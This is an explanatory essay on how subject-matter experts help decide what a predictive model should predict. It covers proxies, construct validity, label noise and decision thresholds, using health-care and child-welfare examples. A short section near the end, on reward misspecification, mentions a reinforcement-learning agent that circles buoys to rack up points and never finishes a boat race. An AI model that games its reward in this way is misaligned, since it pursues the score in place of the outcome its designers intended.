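# Deciding what a predictive model should optimise: the role of subject-matter experts

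## Targets, labels and success criteria in a predictive model

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a case, usually a future event, from facts already on record. Banks use such models to estimate who will miss a loan payment, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. Most are built with machine learning, in which a computer, rather than a person, finds the rule for turning facts into an estimate by searching for the one that best reproduces past outcomes. People still have to decide which outcome the model should reproduce, and this is hard because the thing they care about is often missing from the records. The decision takes knowledge that the data scientists who build models may not have, so it calls for subject-matter experts, who have working knowledge of the field, such as nurses, teachers or caseworkers.

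A hypothetical hospital runs a programme that gives people with complicated illnesses weekly phone calls from nurses and longer appointments. The programme has 200 places, and the hospital has 40,000 patients, too many for staff to assess one by one. So the managers ask for a score and plan to offer places to the 200 patients who score highest. They want the score to find the patients who most need extra care.

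### How a model learns from labels

The data scientists begin by collecting *features* (X) from the records of past patients. These are the recorded facts that the model will use as input, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier visits. They also need a *target variable* (Y), the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Suppose they pick emergency admission to hospital within the next twelve months. Each patient's *label* is then 1 if they had such an admission and 0 if they did not.

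The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) describes this set-up, known as supervised learning, as the search for a function f that best captures the relationship between features and labels. "Best" needs a number behind it, and the number comes from a *loss function*. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a loss function gives the cost of each possible prediction for a given true outcome. Squared error is a common choice. If the model gives a patient a 0.2 chance of an emergency admission and she has one, the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If she stays out of hospital, it is (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04. Training means finding the f with the lowest average loss over the n patients in the records:

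average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and the label of patient i, and ℓ is the loss function. The hospital wants to minimise the expected loss over all patients, including future ones. The average over old records is only an estimate of this expected loss, so data scientists hold some records back from training and test the finished model on them.

The formula does not include need. The same training procedure produces a model that predicts emergency admissions or hospital bills, depending on which are used as labels.

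### One function for the proxy, another for the prediction

Need is a *construct* (Y*), something the users care about but cannot observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the term into the debate about computer systems from the quantitative social sciences, where researchers have long had to infer constructs such as socioeconomic status from things they can observe. Every such inference rests on assumptions. A target variable that stands in for a construct is a *proxy*. Emergency admission and next year's cost of care are both possible proxies for need.

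Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, separate the two jobs involved. Write U for all the outcomes that the dataset happens to hold. Then:

Y = g(U): people build the proxy out of recorded outcomes

f(X) ≈ Y: the model predicts the proxy from the features

The function g may pick one column of the data or combine several, as in "an emergency admission or a death within the year". Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, had to build something more elaborate for two Swedish ambulance centres. Dispatchers there sometimes have one free ambulance and two or more patients waiting for it, but no record shows how badly each caller needed it. The team chose four recorded outcomes as proxies: abnormal findings when the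 crew first examined the patient, a drive to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and a hospital stay within 72 hours or death within 30 days. They trained a model to predict each outcome and added up the four predictions with weights of 4:2:1:1.

Guo and colleagues' main point is that a computer can train and score f, because Y is in the data, but not g, because Y* is not. They therefore judge a proxy by its *performance*, or how accurately a model can predict it, and its *relevance*, or how faithfully it represents the construct. Testing can measure performance, but someone who knows the field has to judge relevance.

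Spangler and colleagues used data to set the Swedish weights, so that the combined score would behave like the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which clinicians work out from vital signs. The weights still depended on a judgement that NEWS is a good measure of how urgently someone needs help. The team made that judgement on medical grounds, because earlier studies had validated NEWS in many groups of adult patients and a patient's vital signs come before the outcomes in the chain of causes.

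Relevance and performance can pull against each other. Guo and colleagues give the case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians would like a warning twelve hours before onset, but at that point the signals in the record are sparse and the model may do badly. A warning three or six hours ahead is less relevant and may still be more useful, because the model can get it right. (In their own experiment, participants who saw only performance figures drifted towards less relevant proxies.)

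### Three levels of success

People mean quite different things when they say that a model "works". A *success criterion* is the standard they judge it by, and it has at least three levels: the loss that training minimises, the metric that data scientists report from testing, and the real-world result that somebody wanted.

A model can improve on the loss without improving on the metric. Data scientists choose a loss partly because a computer can minimise it efficiently, and they choose a metric for people to read. In the example, the hospital has 200 places, so only the top of the ranking matters to it. But the loss is averaged over all 40,000 patients, most of them fairly healthy, and a model can lower that average by predicting slightly better for patients who would never rank near the top 200.

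A model that scores better on a metric may not produce better results in use. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) shows that a perfect prediction ranks first for every task, but two imperfect ones can swap ranks when the task changes. Since every real model is imperfect, no general metric can determine which of two models will serve a given decision better.

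A model can do well at one level and badly at another, as a trial in south Wales shows. In *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) studied PRISM, a score for the risk of emergency admission that general practices could use to choose patients for closer attention, much as in the hospital example. Thirty-two practices with 230,099 patients began without the score and received it in random order, so the team could compare care before and after while allowing for wider trends. PRISM did well on the usual test metric, with a c statistic of 0.749. This means that, given one patient who went on to have an emergency admission and one who did not, it ranked the first higher about three times in four. It did, however, underestimate the risk for the patients at highest risk. Once practices had the score, emergency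 admissions rose by 1% and health-care costs rose by £76 per patient. Patients reported somewhat better physical health and slightly lower satisfaction, and Snooks and colleagues found no net gain to set against the cost.

Why it went wrong is less certain. Snooks and colleagues suggest that the score, together with payments to practices for managing high-risk patients, made doctors more aware of unmet needs and readier to send people to hospital. If so, some of the extra admissions may have been good care, and a count of admissions was a poor criterion even at the third level. The target is also a problem. By the estimate they cite, only about one emergency admission in five is avoidable, so predicting who is most likely to be admitted does not identify the people whom extra attention would keep out of hospital. *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, the protocol for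 a follow-up study across England, describes the consequences of such tools as unclear.

A model can also fail at the third level by changing nothing. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) summarises a trial with 1,303 patients in a Dutch emergency department, where a score for the risk of death within 31 days reached 0.84 on the same scale as the c statistic, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' intuition. But the doctors saw the score only after they had examined the patient and drawn up a preliminary plan, and they changed the plan for only one patient out of 644. The trial was too small to rule out effects on most clinical outcomes, but an effect seems unlikely when only one plan changed.

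*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) concludes that a model in use is more like a policy than a prediction problem, and that evaluators should measure how much introducing it changes the outcome people care about. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) adds that the same model with the same threshold can lead to different outcomes depending on working arrangements and how staff use it, and that health records may not show whether anyone used the model.

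The Swedish ambulance trial had a better result. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the patient with the higher NEWS (counting ties as correct) in 68.3% of cases with the tool, against 62.5% without it. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the trial stopped short of its planned size. The result is evidence of better decisions, which is closer to the third level than a test metric, but it is not evidence of better patient outcomes.

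### Kinds of construct validity

If g has no test score, people need another way to examine it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a target variable measures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree rather than simply present or absent, and that the case for it has to come from several kinds of evidence. They distinguish seven kinds, of which six matter most here.

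Measurements have *face validity* if they look plausible. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in health care and education. One had derived a disease label from diagnostic codes and checked it by comparing the share of patients with the label to the known prevalence of the disease. A large mismatch meant that the label was wrong, but a match proves little, as is usual with face validity.

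*Content validity* is whether the label captures the whole of the construct and nothing outside it. Emergency admission, as a label for need, misses patients who cope badly at home but never call an ambulance. A team can't check content validity until it has defined the construct. "Need" could mean how ill a person is now or how much the programme would help them, and these definitions produce different lists of patients.

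For *convergent validity*, the team compares the label with an established measure of the same construct. The hospital might ask experienced nurses to rate a sample of patients with a validated scale and see whether the ratings rise and fall with the label. The established measure must itself be valid, since two labels that both come from billing records, for example, will agree even if both miss the same information.

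A label with poor *discriminant validity* measures something other than the construct. Guerdan and colleagues asked participants to consider length of hospital stay as a measure of how ill patients are. One objected that a person can spend twelve hours in an emergency department for reasons unrelated to sickness, such as short staffing or crowding. A model trained on that label would partly predict how busy the hospital was.

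*Predictive validity* is the extent to which the label is associated with other things that ought to follow from the construct and that played no part in building the label. Despite its name, it is not the accuracy of f on new patients. If emergency admission measures need, patients with that label should also tend to have worse blood tests and more trouble with daily tasks. (Jacobs and Wallach's seventh kind, hypothesis validity, is the extent to which the measurements support substantial hypotheses about the construct, and some traditions merge the two.) Cost of care fails the test of predictive validity, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. This is an example of *label bias*, an error in a proxy that differs systematically between groups or kinds of case.

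The last kind, *consequential validity*, concerns what happens once people act on the measurements. Suppose the hospital gave extra nurses to the wards with the longest stays. Wards would then have a reason to discharge patients late, and length of stay would become a worse measure of illness. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same effect in American schools, where rating teachers by their pupils' test scores encouraged teaching to the test.

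### Who formulates the problem

*Problem formulation* means turning a practical goal into a prediction task. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) highlights the choice of the target, the inputs and the population to make predictions about. A hospital, for example, would also have to decide how far ahead to predict and which decision the score is for.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team to describe how the team chose what to predict. The process was messier than the conversation between managers and analysts that textbooks tend to place at the start of a project. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its project manager asked for leads of better "quality". Business analysts, who knew the trade, took quality to mean that a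 dealer could finance the person. The data scientists replied that too few dealers shared their decisions, so the group turned to credit scores. The analysts supplied a threshold of 500 from market research and word of mouth. Through a series of proxies, each reasonable enough when proposed, quality had come to mean a credit score above 500. Passi and Barocas call the process a "negotiated translation", and they saw no explicit debate about its ethics.

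Similar groups of people are involved in hospitals and schools. A data scientist in animal health told Guerdan and colleagues about going through clinical notes with a vet to find wrongly labelled animals, and revising the definition of a disease 20 to 30 times. Managers and engineers also influence these choices. Another participant gave up a richer measure of student engagement because product managers and software engineers distrusted it.

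The people a model makes predictions about are the most likely to be absent when its target is chosen. Two patient representatives sat on the management team of the Welsh trial and helped design it, but they were helping to test a score rather than to choose what it predicts. Borrowers had no part in the talks that Passi and Barocas describe. The company halted that project because the model did not work. If it had worked, applicants with a credit score below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even though some dealers had financed people like them before.

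## Why data alone cannot settle what a model should predict

The car-finance team could use its records to test how well a model predicted credit scores above 500, but not whether such a score was a good proxy for quality. Every team that relies on a proxy has a similar problem.

A data scientist can score the model f because the data include the labels. To score the proxy g in the same way, she would have to compare each label y with the patient's true need y*, which the data don't include. If they did, the team would train the model on y* and would not need a proxy. Guerdan and colleagues point out that education researchers can write a mathematics test before collecting the scores, whereas data scientists mostly have to reuse data gathered for another purpose.

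In the notation of probability, where P stands for how often each combination of values occurs:

P(X, Y, Y*) = P(X, Y) × P(Y* | X, Y)

The records are a sample from P(X, Y), and with enough of them a data scientist can estimate this distribution very precisely. But the same records are compatible with any value of P(Y* | X, Y), which is how often patients with given features and a given label are really in need.

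### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 patients at the hospital have high costs, and a model that predicts cost perfectly picks out exactly those 200. The table shows two scenarios that differ only in which patients have a high need for care.

| | High need among the 200 high-cost patients | High need among the other 800 | Share of high-need patients the model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
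| World A | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| World B | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Each patient has the same age, diagnoses and bills in both worlds, so the training data, the model and its perfect test score are also the same. But in world B the model misses 100 of the 200 high-need patients, and their places go to people who need them less. Knowing how common high need is would not help tell the worlds apart, because both have 200 such patients. Cost could be an even worse proxy for need. If 40 of the high-cost patients and 160 of the others were in high need, the rate would be one in five in each group, and the hospital would do just as well by choosing patients at random.

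To tell the worlds apart, someone has to know how costs arise. The billing data don't show why patients skip appointments, but a nurse who has seen patients do so because they can't take time off work has reason to suspect world B.

### Predictive of what?

A feature is predictive only of a particular outcome, though data scientists often call one "predictive" as if that were a property of the feature alone. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients, including 160 of the 200 high-cost patients, live near the hospital. Distance is then a strong predictor of cost, because a patient who lives nearby has a 32% chance of being high-cost, against 8% for one who lives far away.

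In world B, distance from a hospital may not predict need at all. If people who live near a hospital use it more, the 200 high-need patients could be split into 100 near and 100 far. In world A, at least 140 of them would have to live nearby, so distance would predict need fairly well. A list of the model's most important features would be the same in both worlds, because it shows only what predicts cost.

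*Against Predictive Optimization* lists several commercial tools that predict something other than what they are sold to assess. The lender Upstart assesses creditworthiness by predicting repayment or future salary, and SCOR's Velogica assesses life insurance risk by predicting death or the lapse of a policy. Developers of such tools commonly claim high accuracy, but that accuracy is for the outcome predicted, not for the broader quality being assessed.

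### Assumptions about the errors

Statisticians have studied a more hopeful version of the problem, in which the label is the true class with some errors. They often assume that the errors depend only on the true class, not on the features. For the hospital, this would mean that all high-need patients have the same chance of being labelled low-cost, wherever they live and whatever other conditions they have.

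Data on patients' costs and medicines cannot show how well high cost identifies high need. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are high-cost, and 60% of them take five or more medicines, compared with 20% of the other 800. Cost may be a perfect label for need, in which case the same percentages hold for patients with and without high need. But the data would look the same if 225 patients had high need, only 125 of them were in the high-cost group, and 90% of high-need patients and 10% of everyone else took five or more medicines, regardless of cost.

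Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, give a general version of the argument. They start from an account of the truth that fits the records, blend a few of the people without the condition into the description of those with it, and adjust the error rates to compensate. The new account fits the records exactly as well. To escape, they assume that the relationship between features and truth has a particular mathematical form, after which the records do determine the error rates. For a team with no such assumption, the title of *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) is a fair summary. (The Bayes classifier is the best one possible.)

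A team might instead collect several imperfect labels for each case. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which three informative labels per case were enough to recover the error rates, though its own result, which needs fewer assumptions about the labels, suggests that more may be needed. The approach also depends on the labels being independent. In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023), a third label helps when the two added labels are independent of each other given the truth. The hospital could use cost, admissions and prescriptions, but all three are low for a patient who cannot get to a doctor. Because their errors are related, the labels would agree with each other and make a bad proxy look good. Judging whether the errors are independent takes people who know how patients come to have bills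 and prescriptions.

### More data of the same kind

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that theory matters less as datasets grow. They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, which he has kept in check by buying only small bags. Because he always finishes them, the pantry starts ordering large ones. Its predictions of what he will eat are right, and another year of data would improve them, but he wanted it to learn his preferences rather than his lapses in self-control.

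"More data alone is not a solution," they write, because someone has to explain how behaviour relates to what people want. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water.

Recording more variables can help when adding more cases does not, but a team has to know which variables to record. An algorithm trained on radiologists' reports learns to predict what radiologists write, whether or not they were tired. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. As far as they know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

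### Correct labels that answer another question

A label can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1995 project in which Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, helped build models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. His neural network predicted deaths well, scoring 0.86 on the same scale as the c statistic. But another algorithm, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors explained that this was probably because they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthmatic patients low priority for admission.

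The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care. The labels instead recorded who had died under the care they actually got, though there was no reason to think the deaths had been miscounted. Tal uses the term *target specification bias* for a mismatch between the outcome as decision-makers define it and the outcome as the labels record it. He thinks it is common in medicine, because doctors usually want to know what would happen under conditions that never hold in practice.

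Collecting more records from the same hospital would not reveal the bias, since its doctors would keep treating asthmatics first. Tal compares the bias to a systematic error in a measuring instrument, which repeating the measurement does not change. He adds that a standard fairness criterion, which equalises some measure of performance across groups of patients, would not expose it either. An experiment that gave every patient the same care could supply the missing data, but would mean withholding intensive care from people with asthma.

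The strange rule about asthma came from the data, and without it perhaps nobody would have asked the doctors. But a reader who knew no medicine could have mistaken the rule for a discovery. Someone also has to choose which conditions to hold equal. Tal's example of a bad choice is allocating care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. If patients, doctors and insurers disagree about the choice, Tal recommends consulting all of them about what the prediction is for.

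### Checking against a better measure

The most practical answer to the two-worlds argument is to assess the need of a sample of patients directly. If nurses assessed 50 high-cost patients chosen at random, they would find about 45 in high need in world A and about 25 in world B, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They would also have to assess some of the other 800 patients to learn whom the model misses. A modest sample links Y to Y*, and a team that can afford one should usually collect it.

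The sample provides a second measure that somebody trusts more than the first. Someone had to decide that a nurse's assessment reflects need more closely than a bill does, and must be able to defend that decision. Guo and colleagues find that all methods for checking validity, including quantitative ones, require domain knowledge and human judgement.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a biopsy result, one of medicine's "gold standards", is often a pathologist's judgement of a tissue sample. Accurate tests may also leave a skewed record. Tal gives the example of skin cancer in the United States, where Black patients are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so a collection of reliable biopsy results may contain too few of their early cancers.

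Tal draws on metrology, the science of measurement, to answer the worry that checking each measure against another leads to an endless regress. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a caesium atom undisturbed by gravity, magnetism or heat. No laboratory can provide such an atom, and the world's more than a dozen primary atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates. Metrologists use theory and further experiments to work out how far each clock departs from the definition, rather than treating one clock as correct. When they calibrate a less accurate clock against a primary one, they include the remaining uncertainty in the result.

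Tal would like developers to report the accuracy of medical models in the same way, relative to what decision-makers want to know and with a margin for the unknown part of the error. He admits that methods for doing this in machine learning are at an early stage. Medicine also lacks a theory of health need comparable to the physics of caesium, so a realistic margin would probably be wide and partly guesswork.

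### What accurate prediction is evidence of

High accuracy shows that a label follows some pattern, since nobody can predict pure noise, but that pattern may be a systematic error in the label. For example, if patients who live far from the hospital have low bills because they rarely visit, a model can use distance to predict that error. Its test score will go up because the test labels contain the same error.

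Bias from a bad proxy can therefore go unnoticed. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) use examples from health care to show that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this bias is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias. They had already warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health records also measure the features imperfectly.

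Equally accurate models may measure different things. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) imagines two thermometers that each rely on a learned model. Both pass the usual tests, yet their readings differ by an amount that changes with the temperature. A physicist would conclude that at least one of them was not measuring temperature properly. In a case study of temperature sensing, Žliobaitė found models with similar predictive performance that differed systematically in this way, most visibly when conditions changed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models. It argues that a benchmark score supports a wider scientific claim only if further conditions of construct validity hold.

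In poverty research, a team can lose sight of the construct altogether. Household surveys in developing countries may be more than ten years apart, so researchers have trained models to estimate poverty from satellite images or phone records. Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On did this in 2015 with records from Rwanda's dominant mobile network. Their label was a wealth index built from eight phone survey questions, including whether the respondent owned a refrigerator or a motor scooter and how many children lived in the household.

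The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug calls this move *predictive reframing*. The researchers set out to measure poverty but end up predicting one particular measure of it. They then judge the model by how closely it matches that measure, so the evaluation doesn't test whether the measure was the right one. In *AI Operationalism*, Mussgnug argues that researchers who equate poverty with a metric are not merely naive or negligent.

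Mussgnug thinks it is not enough for data scientists to predict the index and for poverty experts to check it separately, because a model can be close to the index, and the index close to poverty, without the model being close to poverty. For example, if predictions correlate at 0.7 with an index, and the index correlates at 0.7 with poverty, the correlation between predictions and poverty can be as low as −0.02. The actual figure depends on where the model's errors in predicting the index fall. Some of these errors may even bring the predictions closer to poverty, for instance in a region where owning a motor scooter is a weak indicator of wealth and satellite images are a better one.

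Mussgnug prefers to treat such a model as a measuring instrument. People set a watch by a more accurate clock, but they use the watch to measure time, not to predict what the clock would show. On this view, developers are responsible for how well the model's output measures poverty and cannot leave that question to whoever supplied the index.

### Targets that take shape in use

So far, need has been treated as a definite quantity that is missing from the records. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that in some tasks the goal is less definite, because people settle what counts as success only by working with a system and reacting to what it produces. Such a target may be *revealed*, when people had a stable aim but could not put it into words, *refined*, when a vague aim gains concrete criteria, or *constituted*, when the standard itself changes.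 Their main example is someone who asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop, looks at the results, and realises that they want a warm neighbourhood café.

The hospital's managers might similarly look at the first list of 200 names, find many patients too ill for weekly phone calls to make a difference, and conclude that by "need" they had meant the chance of benefiting from the programme. They would then have refined their target. If they instead decided to judge the programme by the relief it brought to patients' families, they would have constituted a new target.

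Fourati and colleagues accept that a better AI system could infer many revealed targets, where the preference was there all along, but not constituted ones, which form as the user compares options. Even if a system could predict where a user's preferences will end up, they argue, the user might reject the café if shown it at once, because they would not yet have made the comparisons that make it appealing. The argument rests on examples and an abstract model rather than experiments. It is plausible for pictures, where the user's satisfaction is the standard, and weaker for a hospital, where a patient's need does not depend on what the managers come to like.

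The theory makes it less likely that old records can settle the choice of target, because if people have yet to work out what they want, past data may not contain it. The theory also counts against asking an expert once, at the start, and treating the answer as final. But a change of target is not always an improvement. Fourati and colleagues point out that a target can become clearer without becoming one that people would endorse.

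### Reward misspecification and Goodhart's law

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, call a closely related problem *reward misspecification*. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. If the reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, the agent may find ways to earn it that they never intended. For example, in a boat race with points for hitting buoys, it may circle the same few buoys and never finish. As with the hospital's model, a high score on the quantity people chose to optimise is no evidence that they chose well.

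A fixed predictor does not search for ways to exploit its score. Training does involve a search, but over possible functions rather than actions, and it leaves the past labels unchanged. Once trained, the cost model turns features into estimates and cannot raise patients' bills to make its predictions come true.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It can affect a fixed predictor in two ways. First, choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs tends to select people whose costs overstate their need, even if nobody is gaming the score. Second, people may respond to the score. For example, a clinic that gained funding for each high-scoring patient would have a reason to order more tests. The smart pantry falls between a predictor and an agent, because it predicts what its owner will eat but also fills the shelves,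 which changes the behaviour it learns from next.

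## Writing down the decision and the outcome that matters

A team cannot learn from old records what to predict, so it has to work this out with people who know the field, ideally before anyone looks at which columns the database holds. But these experts often come in late. Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) observe in *Tempo* that most studies with decision-makers take place after developers have finished a model, when changing the task means redoing much of the work.

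### Questions to answer before opening the data

The team starts by writing down the decision that the prediction will inform, because data scientists and experts may have different decisions in mind. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier workshops on a tool for job-placement services. The data scientists were set on predicting who would be unemployed for a long time, while the caseworkers wanted a fundamentally different kind of help.

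The team next needs to settle who makes the decision, when, and what that person will do differently because of the score. Sivaraman and colleagues discuss a two-year study of a hiring tool. Human resources experts had helped choose its features, yet hiring managers rarely followed its suggestions, partly because they could not see how a score should affect their choice. A team can check for this problem early by asking an expert what she would do with a high-scoring case and with a low-scoring one. If the answers are the same, there is little point in building the model.

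The outcome also needs a time window with a start and an end. A year of phone calls from nurses cannot prevent an emergency tomorrow and probably has little effect on an illness ten years away.

The team also has to choose between helping the people at highest risk and helping those who would benefit most. Suppose the hospital's programme would cut one patient's chance of an emergency admission from 60% to 55%, and another's from 30% to 15%. A ranking by risk puts the first patient higher, but the second would benefit three times as much from a place. Some services should still rank by risk, for instance when the team has no evidence about who benefits, or when people think the sickest have the strongest claim to help. The choice is a judgement about what the service is for, and a data scientist should not make it alone by picking a label.

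### A completed specification

For the hospital with 200 places, the managers, two nurses from the programme and a data scientist might fill in a page like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whom to invite to the extra-care programme |
| Who decides, and when | The lead nurse, each January, working from a ranked list |
| Action | Weekly calls from a nurse and longer appointments for a year |
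| Alternative | Usual care from the patient's own doctor |
| Who is eligible | Adults with at least a year of records who can use a telephone |
| Outcome that matters | A serious decline in health that the programme could have prevented |
| Period | From two weeks after the list date, to allow for enrolment, until the end of the year |
| Highest risk or most benefit | Most benefit; patients too ill for phone calls to help go to another service |
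| Cost of errors | Leaving out a patient who would have benefited is nine times as bad as inviting one who would not |
| Limit | 200 places |
| Information the model may use | Records entered by 31 December |
| What staff know and records lack | Who lives alone, who has stopped taking their medicines |
| Who can overrule the score | The lead nurse, with a written reason |
| Evidence of success | Fewer preventable emergencies than among similar patients without a place |
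| Reasons to stop | Nurses reject every available label, or already know the patients at the top of the list |
| Labels to test | None yet; the team looks for them once it agrees on the lines above |

The line about benefit is the hardest to act on because estimating benefit requires data on how similar patients fare with and without the programme, which a new programme doesn't have. A reasonable compromise is to let nurses define which kinds of patient the programme can help and then rank those patients by risk. The sheet should record this so that nobody later mistakes a risk score for an estimate of benefit.

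### From the cost of errors to a threshold

The line about errors determines how high a risk has to be before the hospital acts. Let p be the probability that a patient would benefit. If the hospital invites her, it makes an error costing 1 unit with probability 1 − p. If it leaves her out, it makes an error costing 9 units with probability p. Inviting her is the better choice when

9p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + 9) = 10%

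In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as nine, the threshold is 10%. Among 100 patients at exactly 10% risk, inviting everyone produces 90 false alarms, or 90 units of harm, and inviting nobody misses ten cases, which is also 90 units.

Few nurses would come up with "nine times as bad" unprompted. They would find it easier to say how many unnecessary invitations they would accept to reach one more patient who benefits. An answer of nine gives the same threshold, a one-in-ten chance of benefit. The question is about borderline patients, since most patients near the top of the list should be far more likely to benefit than that.

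The rule assumes that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the patients it puts at 10% turn out to be cases. Many models are not calibrated. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) cites research on dementia in which people with a predicted risk of 40% had an observed risk of only 10%. If a model overstated every risk fourfold, a patient it put at 10% would have a true risk of 2.5%. Acting on 100 such patients would cause about 98 false alarms to avoid misses that are together as bad as about 23 false alarms.

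It also assumes that all misses are equally harmful, and that all false alarms are too. But a missed patient who lives alone may come to more harm than one with family nearby, and the fortieth false alarm in a week does more damage than the first if nurses start to ignore the list. The harm counted for a miss should include only what acting would have prevented. If the nine units cover all the harm a patient suffers and the programme can prevent half of it, the ratio falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%.

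With only 200 places, the hospital may run out of places before it reaches its 10% threshold. If the 200th patient on the list has a 30% chance of benefiting, patients between 10% and 30% are worth inviting but have no place, which is a reason to expand the programme. If only 150 patients are above 10%, the hospital should leave 50 places empty or spend the money on something else.

### Four versions of one sepsis model

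The choices recorded on the time and eligibility lines of the sheet can change a model's measured accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does. Lauritsen and colleagues showed this with 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital, about 6% of which involved sepsis. They kept the data and the five learning algorithms the same and changed only when the model made its predictions and which moments counted as cases.

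The table gives the best result from the five algorithms. AUROC is another name for the c statistic. AUPRC summarises how many of a model's alarms are correct across all possible thresholds, and random guessing would give an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of cases in the data.

| When the model predicts | Cases to non-cases | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before sepsis begins, or at a random moment for patients who never get it | 1 to 15 | 0.906 | 0.466 | 0.063 |
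| Every 6 hours | 1 to 750 | 0.756 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Every 6 hours, once there is some sign of organ trouble | 1 to 483 | 0.747 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Whenever staff assess the patient's early warning score | 1 to 244 | 0.779 | 0.192 | 0.004 |

The version in the first row is of no use on a ward, although its results look by far the best. To run it as tested, a doctor would have to know that sepsis would begin in exactly 12 hours. The model had also learned to associate high blood oxygen levels with sepsis, which is medically wrong. Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the artificial choice of moments caused this.

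A hospital could predict every six hours, but this creates a problem with false alarms. Suppose a model catches 70% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of non-cases. Staff would get about two false alarms for each true one if there were 15 non-cases per case, but more than a hundred if there were 750.

The last version fits how staff work, because a staff member is already at the bedside and has just measured the patient's vital signs. Heart rate was never missing from its data, whereas the other versions lacked it more than a third of the time. Some of its advantage may come from the staff's own judgement, since doctors decide how often to assess each patient and presumably assess the worrying ones more often. Lauritsen and colleagues recommend the same approach outside hospitals. If a family doctor can act on a risk score only when the patient visits, the model should predict at visits rather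 than every week.

An accurate prediction can still come too late to help the people using it. Sivaraman and colleagues mention a sepsis alert that was largely redundant because clinicians had already reached the same judgement. Its developers rebuilt it to predict further ahead.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In child protection, people have disagreed for years about how far ahead to predict. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse the county will investigate. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017), the county investigates every allegation of physical or sexual abuse, but other reports, such as those of unsanitary homes, are harder to judge. A call screener gathers information and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. Since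 August 2016 they have also had an algorithm's score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the county holds hundreds of pieces of data about the people involved, too many for workers to use systematically, and that the score should help most when the call leaves the risk unclear.

The score reflects the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the human services department that runs the tool, reports that the developers used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and at first predicted two outcomes, removal and a further referral. They later dropped further referrals because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, screeners knew that some parents in custody disputes kept reporting each other.

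The score also sets some default decisions. If the score is 18 or above and there is a child under 16 in the household, the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or below and all the children are at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

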